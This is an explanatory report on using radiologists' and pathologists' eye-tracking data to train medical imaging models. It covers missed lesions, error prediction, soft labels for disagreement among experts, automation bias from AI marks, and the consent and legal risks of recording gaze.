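Even a large number of misses need not give a model a blind spot. Suppose readers never raise false alarms, as in the Ohio State experiment. Let p(x) be the probability that tissue with appearance x is diseased, and let m(x) be the share of such lesions that readers miss. A network trained on the readers' labels for long enough will learn to predict

$$q(x)=p(x)\,\big(1-m(x)\big)$$

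If readers miss 46% of lesions regardless of how the lesions look, all the model's scores shrink by the same proportion. Tissue with a 90% chance of disease gets a score of 0.49, and tissue with a 30% chance gets 0.16. The ranking is still correct, so lowering the cut-off compensates for the smaller scores.

The ranking can change if readers miss some kinds of lesion more than others. Suppose readers miss 80% of faint lesions and 10% of conspicuous ones. Faint tissue with a 90% chance of disease then gets a score of 0.18, while conspicuous tissue with a 30% chance gets 0.27. More recordings from the same readers won't correct this, because the network has already learned what the labels contain.

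It matters whether missed lesions look different from detected ones, and the evidence is mixed. Manning and colleagues measured the size, contrast and edge sharpness of 81 nodules and found no significant difference between the nodules radiologists missed and those they detected, though they acknowledge that their nodules covered a limited range. Williams and Drew describe another chest X-ray study in which size and conspicuity did predict detection. The PathoGaze1.0 pathologists often missed small deposits, so a network trained on their diagnoses or fixations would have too few examples of small deposits to learn from.

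### Misses that leave a trace

Gaze is most likely to contain something that the report lacks when the reader makes a recognition or decision error. These errors made up 70% of the misses in the chest X-ray study by Kundel and colleagues, and about a third in the Ohio State data. That third was about 66 readings in which the pathologist's eyes landed on or near a tumour that she didn't report.

Manning and colleagues found that when radiologists correctly judged a location to be normal, they did so within a second 80% of the time. They suggest telling radiologists that the longer they deliberate before calling a location normal, the more likely they are to be wrong. Software could detect when a radiologist looks at a location for a long time without reporting it, and prompt them to reconsider. Such prompts helped in Kundel and colleagues' feedback experiment, described in the previous section.

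#### Predicting an error from the recording

Several teams have trained software to predict whether a diagnosis is wrong. In *Investigating the link between radiologists' gaze, diagnostic decision, and image content* (2013), Tourassi, Voisin and colleagues combined gaze, readers' opinions and image features. Their program identified 59% of the readers' errors while accepting 97.3% of their correct diagnoses. But the data came from six readers and 20 mammograms, so there were few errors to learn from.

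*Predicting diagnostic error in radiology via eye-tracking and image analytics* (2013) reports an AUROC of 0.79 for predicting readers' diagnostic errors on 40 mammography cases. Models fitted to individual readers worked better for experienced readers (0.84) than for less experienced ones (0.67). Experienced readers may err more consistently, although only two of the six readers were experts.

*Longitudinal anatomical attention maps for recognizing diagnostic errors from radiologists’ eye movements* (Anikina, Ibragimova and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest radiology test. Four radiologists each read 1,000 chest X-rays. The model processes each reading one fixation at a time and tracks which parts of the anatomy the radiologist has viewed so far. It reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a simpler program that received only gaze statistics. Readings that ended in an error tended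 to have more fixations and more switches between the left and right lung.

An AUROC of 0.69 from gaze alone shows that the recordings contain some information about errors, but extra fixations and repeated switching could simply be signs of a difficult image. The paper doesn't report how well the same network would do with the image and no gaze, which would show how much of the 0.79 came from recognising hard cases. The definition of an error is also narrow. A reading counted as an error only if the radiologist mentioned none of the abnormalities present, or reported one on a normal X-ray. A radiologist who named one of three abnormalities apparently counted as correct, and 318 of the 1,000 X-rays had three or more.

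Viewport logs can predict errors too. In *Machine learning classification of diagnostic accuracy in pathologists interpreting breast biopsies*, Brunyé, Booth and colleagues (2024) logged how 140 pathologists, most of them residents, each moved around 14 slides. Their best program used 30 features of these logs to predict whether each diagnosis was right or wrong. It had an AUROC of 0.86 and an accuracy of 81%, compared with 58% for always guessing "wrong".

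Some of the most informative features can be computed only when the answer is already known. For example, pathologists who got the diagnosis right spent 39% of their time on the region that an expert panel considered critical, compared with 24% for those who got it wrong. On a new slide, nobody has marked that region yet. Such features can be used to train residents on slides with known answers, but the 0.86 doesn't show how well the program would catch errors in a hospital.

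#### Recovering a missed finding

*Enhancing Radiological Diagnosis* (Awasthi, Le and colleagues, 2024) presents CoRaX, which is designed to name the finding a radiologist missed and show where it is, rather than only predict that something is wrong. The radiologist submits the X-ray, her report and her gaze recording after she has finished. On 271 X-rays, CoRaX recovered 71 of 93 missing abnormalities and made nine false suggestions.

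But the radiologists hadn't missed these abnormalities. Awasthi and colleagues simulated the misses by deleting or negating findings in reports from EGD-CXR and REFLACX, because no collection of confirmed real misses was available, according to *Improving Chest X-ray Accuracy with Collaborative AI*. The gaze recordings therefore come from radiologists who had recognised each abnormality and were describing it aloud. In a real search error, the radiologist would not look at the lesion, and in a real recognition error, they would look at it only briefly.

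CoRaX also doesn't use gaze to decide what is missing from the report. One component compares the X-ray with the report and adds any abnormality that appears to be missing. Another uses the gaze recording to locate it. RADAR, a system described in *Beyond the First Read* (2025), does the whole task without gaze and found 78% of simulated misses, close to CoRaX's 76%. However, only 44% of RADAR's suggestions were correct, and the two systems were tested on different data, so it's unclear whether gaze explains any of the difference.

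### Second lesions and unexpected ones

A reader who has found one abnormality in an image becomes less likely to report another. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search, because early researchers assumed that readers were satisfied with their first finding and stopped looking. The effect can account for up to a third of errors in some kinds of radiology, according to *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021).

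The original explanation has not held up well. Berbaum and colleagues found that radiologists spent as long on X-rays with several abnormalities as on X-rays with one. Samuel and colleagues found that radiologists spent less time on X-rays with several, but their study had a 30-second limit, and the radiologists ran out of time on more than 80% of the images. In laboratory searches, people nearly always keep looking after they find the first target.

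Adamo and colleagues describe two other explanations. One is that finding a target primes the reader to look for similar things. In a simulated baggage search, people missed fewer second targets when the two were identical, but they still missed some. The other is that the first target uses up attention and working memory. People find more second targets if the first disappears after they find it, and are especially likely to miss a target they fixate 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first. Both effects probably contribute.

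Eye tracking suggests that the type of miss varies with the examination. Wu and Wolfe report that Berbaum and colleagues found very few search errors among these misses on chest X-rays, where 35% were recognition errors and 58% were decision errors. In some abdominal examinations, search errors were the main type. Gaze might therefore help recover second lesions on chest X-rays, but it would often be no use in abdominal examinations.

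Satisfaction of search is a systematic miss that can change a model's ranking, because the miss rate m depends on what else is in the image. Suppose radiologists miss 20% of a certain type of nodule when it is the only finding and 50% when the patient also has a pneumothorax. A network trained on their reports would give a shadow with a 90% chance of being such a nodule a score of 0.72 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. It would discount nodules in patients with a pneumothorax for no medical reason. Gaze supervision could add to this effect if the heatmap is brightest over the first finding and dim over the second.

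#### The gorilla in the CT scan

Experts also miss things they aren't looking for. In the chest CT experiment described earlier, 20 of 24 radiologists overlooked a gorilla the size of a matchbook. It spanned five slices, and people saw it easily in control conditions. The radiologists who missed it spent nearly six seconds on those slices, but looked at the gorilla itself for only about a third of a second. By Kundel's rule, most of these misses would be recognition errors.

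The usual explanation is that the radiologists had focused their attention on finding small, round, white nodules, and a large black gorilla did not match. Radiologists have objected that gorillas don't occur in lungs, whereas someone looking for pneumonia knows that she might find a nodule. Wu and Wolfe accept this and describe a follow-up in which non-experts searched for specific pictures and also for anything in a few broad categories, such as animals or hats. The non-experts missed over 30% of the category targets, although they knew to look for them.

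A gaze recording used for training depends on what the reader was asked to find. A gaze mask could easily leave out the gorilla, because the radiologists looked at it so briefly. A model trained on recordings of a nodule search might do well on nodules but badly on a broken rib or a liver mass at the edge of the scan.

### Pooling readers

Using several readers should help, because one may look where another didn't. If $q_i$ is the chance that a reader misses lesion i, the share of N lesions that all k readers miss is

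$$M_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i^{\,k}$$

Pooling the findings of readers who work separately removes more of the accidental misses than of the misses readers share. If each reader has the same 46% chance of missing every lesion, three readers together miss about 10% of lesions and ten miss about 0.04%. If instead half the lesions are easy, with a 10% chance of a miss, and half are hard, with an 82% chance, the average is still 46%, but three readers together miss 28% and ten miss 7%, almost all of them hard lesions.

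Radiologists seem to share some habits that lead to misses. The five in REFLACX all spent most of their time looking at the centre of the chest, so all five could miss a lesion near the edge. For pathology, researchers could count the tumours in the PathoGaze1.0 recordings that none of the ten pathologists fixated, and compare that count with the number expected if the pathologists' misses were independent.

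Pooling several readers might help a model report findings that most of them miss. GazeX learned from all five REFLACX radiologists, and in one example from Lee and colleagues it reported a cloudy area behind the heart that only one of the radiologists had reported. However, their comparison of misses takes the majority's report as the truth, and by that standard GazeX raised a false alarm. Such a comparison cannot reveal a miss that most readers share, and it counts a model as wrong when it reports what they missed.

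#### The model as a second reader

The same reasoning applies when a model checks a radiologist's work. Suppose the radiologist misses 20% of findings and the model misses 27%. If their misses are independent, the model misses 27% of the findings she missed, so 5.4% of all findings go undetected. If the model misses everything she misses, it catches none of the findings she missed, and 20% go undetected. In AuntMinnieEurope's *When AI and radiologists miss the same thing*, a researcher named Mehrizi says the most dangerous situation is when "both human and AI look at the same thing, and drift together."

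Wolfe argues in AuntMinnie's *Can eye gaze data from radiologists make AI more human?* that learning from gaze could make a model a better partner for a person doing the same task. That may be true of a model that works alongside a radiologist and has to explain its output to her, but a model meant to catch what she missed is more useful if it searches differently from her.

A model could also pass misses on to trainees. *RadAI* (2026) turns predicted gaze into narrated teaching videos, partly to reduce search errors. It predicts the gaze from an X-ray and its report, and matches each stretch of gaze to a finding. If the radiologist who wrote the report missed something, the report won't mention it, and the video may teach trainees to overlook it too.

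### Has anyone tested for inheritance?

No published experiment appears to test directly whether a model trained on gaze misses the same lesions as the readers it learned from. The error-prediction studies test whether gaze reveals a miss, and the studies of gaze-trained models mostly report overall accuracy, which can rise even if the model gets worse at finding the lesions that readers overlook.

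The indirect evidence is mixed. Saab and colleagues' result with small pneumothoraces counts against the idea that a model simply inherits a reader's misses. So does the improvement Ling and colleagues got by adding places their own model had identified to the fixation maps. A network that has learned what tumour looks like can evidently recognise some of it where no pathologist looked. But these places may have held tumour much like the tumour the pathologists did view, and it is harder to say whether a network would recognise lesions that look different.

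PathoGaze1.0 would allow a direct test. Researchers could train one network on the gaze of the pathologist who missed 8 of the 45 cancerous slides and an identical one on the gaze of the pathologist who missed 33, using the same slides and the same number of tiles. They would train a third on the tumour outlines instead of gaze, and test all three on new slides, sorted by how many pathologists had missed the tumour. If misses pass into the model, the network trained on the weaker reader's gaze should trail the other two most on the tumours that pathologists usually miss. If it trails equally on all tumours, the cause is more likely to be noisy training data in general.

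### Keeping misses out

The most obvious remedy is to take the labels from a source other than the reader's diagnosis. A biopsy can show that a slide or mammogram contains cancer even if the reader called it normal. With a correct label, the reader's long looks at a dismissed lesion become useful training data. If the reader never looked at the lesion, the gaze data may pull the model's attention away from it, but the classification penalty works against that pull.

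Biopsy records are also incomplete, because doctors take tissue only where somebody suspects disease. A lesion that everyone overlooks may never get a biopsy. Wolfe notes that a patient with a missed cancer may leave the clinic, and the researchers never learn of the error. Following patients for several years reveals some of these misses. If a cancer appears later, researchers can check whether it was already visible in the earlier image. Wolfe cites an estimate that screening misses 20 to 30% of breast cancers, so there should be many such images.

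A correct label for the whole image doesn't give the lesion's location. The network also needs to process the whole image, and preferably to learn from many images without gaze. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues' network had gaze for less than 1% of its training X-rays, so anything the radiologists didn't look at could affect only a small part of the training. But the remaining labels came from reports, so they left out findings that the radiologists who wrote those reports had missed.

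Developers can also change the attention penalty so that gaze only ever adds attention:

$$L_{\text{bonus}}=\frac{1}{XY}\sum_{x,y}\max\big(0,\;G(x,y)-A(x,y)\big)^2$$

The loss now penalizes the network for too little attention to a place the expert viewed, but not for attention to a place she didn't. If gaze is 0.8 and attention is 0.3, the penalty is still 0.25. For the missed lesion in the earlier example, where gaze is 0 and attention is 0.6, the penalty falls from 0.36 to 0.

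This gives up one of the main reasons for using gaze. An expert looks at neither a hospital marker in the corner of an X-ray nor a lesion she overlooks, so gaze alone can't distinguish the two. A penalty or mask that suppresses everything unviewed will suppress both, while a one-sided penalty will suppress neither. An automatic outline of the chest can be used to suppress markers outside the body without affecting the lungs, but to detect shortcuts inside the body, developers would have to test the network by altering the image.

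## Supervising AI where only experts can judge

Patients can't tell whether an AI system has read a biopsy correctly, and neither can most of the engineers who built it. The experts who can are scarce and often disagree. Thai and colleagues put the average accuracy of pathologists' diagnoses at about 70% and say that a second pathologist does little to make diagnoses more consistent. Meanwhile, models have caught up with specialists on some tasks. The review *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* reports that algorithms grade prostate cancer better than non-specialist pathologists and about as well as specialists. To improve models further, developers need a way to find out who is right when a model and the experts disagree.

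### Where the right answer comes from

A reference standard is what researchers treat as correct when they score a reading. For some tasks, it includes evidence that the reader never had, as with the CAMELYON16 lymph node slides, which Thai and colleagues used for PathoGaze1.0. Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018) describe in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* how they established which slides contained cancer and where.

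The first labels came from the hospitals' pathology reports. A laboratory technician and a PhD student then examined all 399 slides and outlined the cancer, and one of two breast pathologists checked the outlines. If a slide was unclear, the team looked at the next slice of the same tissue, treated with a stain for keratin, a protein that breast cancer cells contain and most lymph node cells lack. The team also used this stain to guide the outlines. In one pair of images from Litjens and colleagues, a deposit that is hard to see with the ordinary stain is easy to see with the keratin stain.

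The extra stain makes checking a diagnosis much easier than reaching one, so a technician can help mark tumours that a specialist might overlook on the ordinary slide. The stain is also how researchers can tell that the Ohio State pathologists missed cancer on nearly half of the cancerous slides. If the standard had been a majority vote of those pathologists, any cancerous slide that most of them missed would have counted as healthy.

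Even this standard has gaps. Up to 15 slides may contain cancer that nobody outlined. In the original labels, 82 slides have a deposit more than 2 mm across, but Thai and colleagues measured the outlines and found only 58. The labels began with hospital reports, which may have drawn on other slices of the same node. Litjens and colleagues looked for slides where the best algorithms disagreed with the standard, and corrected 3 of the 1,399 slides in the full collection.

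For other tasks, expert opinion is the standard. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by its architecture, using the Gleason system, in which pattern 3 still resembles normal glands and pattern 5 resembles them least. No stain shows whether a gland is misshapen enough to count as pattern 4, though stains can help show that tissue is cancerous. Following patients for years can show whether higher grades go with worse outcomes on average, but not whether a pathologist graded a particular gland correctly.

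### Keeping the disagreement

When experts disagree and no further test can settle the matter, researchers usually take a majority vote. In *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025) instead kept every vote. They recruited 54 pathologists from ten countries, with a median of 15 years' experience, to annotate 1,015 small images of prostate tissue. Three pathologists marked each image with explanations for its grade, such as "poorly formed glands". The table shows how often they agreed about the same pixel.

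| Level of detail | All three agreed | Two agreed | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleason pattern | 61.3% | 36.2% | 2.5% |
| Explanation | 45.4% | 41.1% | 13.6% |
| Detailed explanation | 30.0% | 37.8% | 32.2% |

The top row probably overstates how well pathologists agree on grades, because the annotators received each image with areas already marked as pattern 3, 4 or 5. Their job was to explain the grade, although they could choose an explanation from another pattern if they disagreed.

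A soft label records the share of experts who chose each answer. If two pathologists call a pixel "poorly formed glands" and one calls it "individual glands", the label is 2/3 and 1/3. A common training penalty is

$$L=-\sum_c y_c\ln p_c$$

where $y_c$ is the share of experts who chose class c and $p_c$ is the probability the network gives it. If the network gives 0.95 and 0.05, the penalty is 1.03. It falls to 0.64, its minimum, when the network's probabilities match the experts' shares. With a majority vote, the label is 1 and 0, and the confident network's penalty is only 0.05. Training on majority votes therefore rewards the network for being certain where the experts were not.

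Soft labels helped a great deal when the network learned the explanations. Mittmann and colleagues converted the network's predictions to Gleason patterns and averaged the Dice score over the classes. With the penalty above, the score was 0.625 with soft labels and 0.168 with majority votes. When the network learned Gleason patterns directly, soft labels made little difference, as one would expect if the annotators mostly agreed. Majority voting also discarded the 13.6% of tissue pixels on which no two pathologists chose the same explanation.

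Comedonecrosis, dead tissue inside a tumour gland, is an important sign of risk, but pathologists marked it rarely and seldom agreed on it. The final model gave it some probability but consistently ranked another explanation higher, so a map showing only the most likely explanation would leave it out. If one pathologist in three marks comedonecrosis, the soft label is 1/3 whether the other two missed it or she was mistaken.

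Gaze data could help interpret disagreement between experts. Suppose one of three radiologists reports a nodule. If the other two never looked near it, they didn't judge it, and a label of 1/3 (the fraction who reported it) is too low. If both examined it for three seconds and still didn't report it, the disagreement is real. PathoGaze1.0 has enough data to try this, since ten pathologists read the same 60 slides, and the tumour outlines would show whether labels adjusted for gaze are more accurate. Tracker error and peripheral vision would make it harder to tell whether a reader had examined a small lesion.

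### Outcomes and process

All the labels so far supervise outcomes, meaning they reward a model for its final answer. A model that correctly reports pneumonia gets full credit even if it responded to a hospital marker in the corner of the image. Process supervision rewards the steps that lead to an answer, such as examining the right part of the lung and ruling out a similar disease. It is most appealing when nobody can confirm the answer, because an expert may still be able to tell a sound step from a bad one.

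Records of expert reasoning take a lot of work to produce. The Gleason annotations took from March to October 2023, and PathStream relied on pathologists' written descriptions of 1,791 examinations. Gaze takes much less extra work because experts produce it during their normal reading. Lee and colleagues treat gaze as supervision of reasoning, and define expert behaviour as the gaze patterns that radiologists share when they examine a given disease and region.

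Eye-tracking records where an expert looked but not what they concluded, so it is most useful for checking coverage. Someone with little training could see that a radiologist never looked at the base of the left lung, even if they couldn't say whether it was diseased. It would still take another expert to judge whether she was right to dismiss a shadow she had looked at.

### Displaying a path without using it

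GazeX can present an inspection path with its findings, and Lee and colleagues describe these paths as evidence that clinicians can verify. A radiologist can check whether the highlighted spot shows the finding, but she can't tell from the path whether the model used that spot. The model could base a finding of fluid around the left lung on another part of the image, then display the path a radiologist would have taken to find the fluid.

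A model can learn to predict scanpaths without using them to classify images. GazeWorld, for example, processes an X-ray row by row when it classifies one.

If a model writes out its path across the image before its answer, an auditor can edit the path to test whether the answer depends on it. For example, she could replace a visit to the left lung with one to the right lung and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same whatever path she inserts, it doesn't depend on the path.

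A safer approach is to build the model so that it has to use what it displays. Mittmann and colleagues' grading model predicts explanations, and fixed rules turn each one into a Gleason pattern, so the grade depends only on the explanation. Tissue labelled "poorly formed glands", for example, becomes pattern 4. A scanpath model could work similarly if it received only the patches on its path. AdaptivePath, which zooms in on selected regions of a slide, comes fairly close to this. Both designs can still allow shortcuts, because a network can label a gland correctly for the wrong reason or use a misleading feature inside the patches it receives.

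A search path that looks expert could also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Mittmann and colleagues cite evidence that heatmaps carry a high risk of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A familiar search path might well have the same effect on a radiologist.

### When a model sees more than the expert

Training a model to look where experts look could limit it if it is able to use signs that they ignore. This limitation is very hard to detect when a panel of experts is the only standard. Suppose the panel is right in 90% of cases. A model that is always right would agree with the panel 90% of the time, while a model that copies even the panel's errors would agree 100% of the time. Algorithms from the PANDA Challenge, a prostate-grading competition, reached agreement scores of 0.862 and 0.868 with specialists, but it is impossible to tell from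 those scores how much of the remaining disagreement was due to the specialists' errors.

Patient outcomes can partly replace expert panels as a way to check a model. The prostate cancer review describes researchers who used a model's scores to split Gleason patterns into finer steps, such as 3.5 and 4.5. The finer grades separated patients by risk more accurately. So a model trained to reproduce a human scale can make useful distinctions that the scale leaves out.

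It is less clear whether gaze would suppress such distinctions. VCC-Net did better with its own maps than with the radiologist's gaze, but Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues' network, which had gaze data for very few of its X-rays, detected disease about as well with gaze as without it. A small amount of gaze data among many independent labels probably can't limit what a model learns by much. The danger is greater where gaze shapes most of what the model learns and the same experts supply the test labels.

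### Gaze during AI-assisted reading

Radiologists increasingly read with AI marks on the screen, and those marks affect where they look. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without a commercial AI system. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) tracked three radiologists reading 180 chest X-rays. The researchers simulated the AI's boxes, taking the correct ones from the image collection's annotations and having a radiologist place the wrong ones by hand. They told the readers that the boxes came from an AI with 80% sensitivity and specificity. The chest X-ray figures below are for the 96 images in which a box correctly marked a lesion.

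| Change with AI marks | Mammograms | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the lesion | +1.0 s | +1.3 s |
| Time to first look at the lesion | No clear change | −1.3 s |
| Share of the breast or lungs covered | −1.6 points | +10.5 points |
| Reading time | No clear change | +4.9 s |

Readers looked longer at the lesion in both studies, but they covered less of the breast in one and more of the lungs in the other. Matsumoto and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the type of image and the task. The order of the sessions may also matter, because their readers always saw the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later. Practice could have made the second session quicker and less thorough.

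In the mammogram study, the AI improved the radiologists' accuracy, raising their AUROC from 0.93 to 0.97. But AI can make readers less accurate when it is wrong. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten British breast-screening readers interpret 60 cases, first alone and then, six weeks later, with AI. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed, and the readers' median sensitivity on those fell from 71% alone to 39% with AI.

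Their gaze changed much less. On the missed cancers, the rate of fixation fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. (The abstract reports shorter fixations on the AI's false alarms, while AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports them on the missed cancers.) Pesapane concludes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that "the visual search itself contracted". It did contract slightly, but that hardly explains why sensitivity nearly halved. The readers probably looked at much the same places but judged them differently.

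On cases where the AI raised a false alarm, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without its prompts to 39% with them. Many of those prompts may have carried low suspicion scores, which could have reassured the readers. But the readers may also have become less willing to call women back in the second round, which would explain both the fewer detections and the fewer false alarms. The result for cancers that the AI did mark would help to separate these explanations.

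Other experiments suggest that the effect is more than a change in caution. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In Matsumoto and colleagues' study, one radiologist found 8 of 12 lesions when no boxes were displayed, but only 2 of the same 12 when the AI appeared to have missed them. The other two radiologists did slightly better in that condition, so developers can't assume that all readers rely on AI equally.

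Pathologists also adjust their answers towards the AI's. Aubreville (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, once alone and once with AI. A simple model of the result is

$$\text{final estimate}=(1-w)\times\text{own estimate}+w\times\text{AI's estimate}$$

If a pathologist would have answered 40% alone but answers 45% after seeing the AI's 60%, then w, the weight on the AI's advice, is 0.25. This weight was clearly above zero and rose under time pressure. AI improved performance overall, but in 7% of cases pathologists abandoned a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice.

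These effects can bias gaze and diagnoses collected from routine work. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, unaided readers would have supplied a correct label for about 71% of the cancers the AI had missed, and assisted readers for only 39%. Those are the most important cancers for training a new version of the AI. Readers would also look longer at cancers the AI marked, partly because of the marks, so a developer could mistake the model's influence on readers for independent confirmation that it was right. Panels have the same problem. If three pathologists see the same AI estimate, their answers will move closer together, and a soft label will show more certainty than the experts had on their own.

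Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before opening the AI's output, which would also keep the AI from influencing the data collected during that reading. Software could save the gaze and provisional diagnosis from the unaided reading, then label everything recorded afterwards as AI-assisted. This wouldn't remove the AI's influence completely, since years of working with AI may change how radiologists search even when it is switched off.

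#### Supervising more capable models

AI safety researchers study how people can supervise systems that outperform them, a problem they call scalable oversight. One proposal is to give the supervisor an AI assistant. The mammogram experiments show a weakness in this idea, because experts did worse than they had alone when the assistant missed a cancer. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) makes the related point that trainees can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes.

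Another approach is to train a capable model on a weaker supervisor's labels and see whether it surpasses the supervisor. Lymph node slides suit this test because the keratin stain provides an answer key that the supervisors didn't have. Researchers could train a model only on the Ohio State pathologists' gaze and diagnoses, then score it on new slides separately against the stain-guided outlines and the pathologists' majority vote. The first score would show whether the model had surpassed its supervisors. The difference between the scores would show how badly a panel can misjudge such a model, which is useful to know for tasks like Gleason grading, where there is no stain to check against.

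### Consent and legal exposure

A gaze recording also shows how a person worked, including their mistakes. Researchers generally ask for consent. Mittmann and colleagues obtained consent from their annotators and offered them co-authorship. The radiologists who took part in Matsumoto and colleagues' study agreed to have their eye movements recorded and used, but didn't know the study's specific purpose.

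Removing names may not be enough to make readers anonymous. PathoGaze1.0 identifies its pathologists only by codes, but it names their department and publishes their individual misses. It also labels them by experience, and two of the four experience groups in the first experiment had only two members each. A colleague might be able to work out who missed what.

Lawyers have already used records of how a radiologist worked. Health Imaging's *Malpractice watchers* describes a case in which a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain and the patient died the next day. The plaintiff's lawyer subpoenaed the radiologist's keystrokes, which showed an average of half a second on each of almost 700 head and neck CTs (presumably single images). The case settled for $2 million, which Health Imaging reports the radiologist paid, while Radiology Business names Tenet Healthcare in what appears to be the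 same case. At the time of the Radiology Business report, the American College of Radiology had no standard for minimum viewing time.

According to Health Imaging, Kulkarni and colleagues call keystroke data without context "worse than useless" because a jury can't tell how long a reading should take. Gaze data would be even easier to misuse. When radiologists in Gommers and colleagues' study read without AI, their fixations covered only 11.1% of the breast. A lawyer could tell a jury that a radiologist "looked at a ninth of the breast", and the jury might not realise that this is normal. If the recording showed that she had looked straight at the cancer, the lawyer could call her careless for dismissing it. But the recording could also help her defence if it showed that she had searched as thoroughly as her colleagues do.

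Reading a scan without AI first may offer radiologists some legal protection as well as cleaner data. AJMC (2026) reports on a mock-jury study about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Jurors were more likely to think he had met the duty of care if he had read the scan once without AI and again with it than if he had read it only once, with AI (AuntMinnie, *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*).

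A hospital that wants to record gaze during routine work would need to tell its staff who can see the recordings, how long it will keep them and whether managers or courts could obtain them. Readers who fear that the recordings will be used against them may start looking at parts of an image only to show that they looked, which would make the data worse. The hospital could delete the raw recordings after extracting the training data, but then nobody could check later whether a reader had been following the AI's marks.
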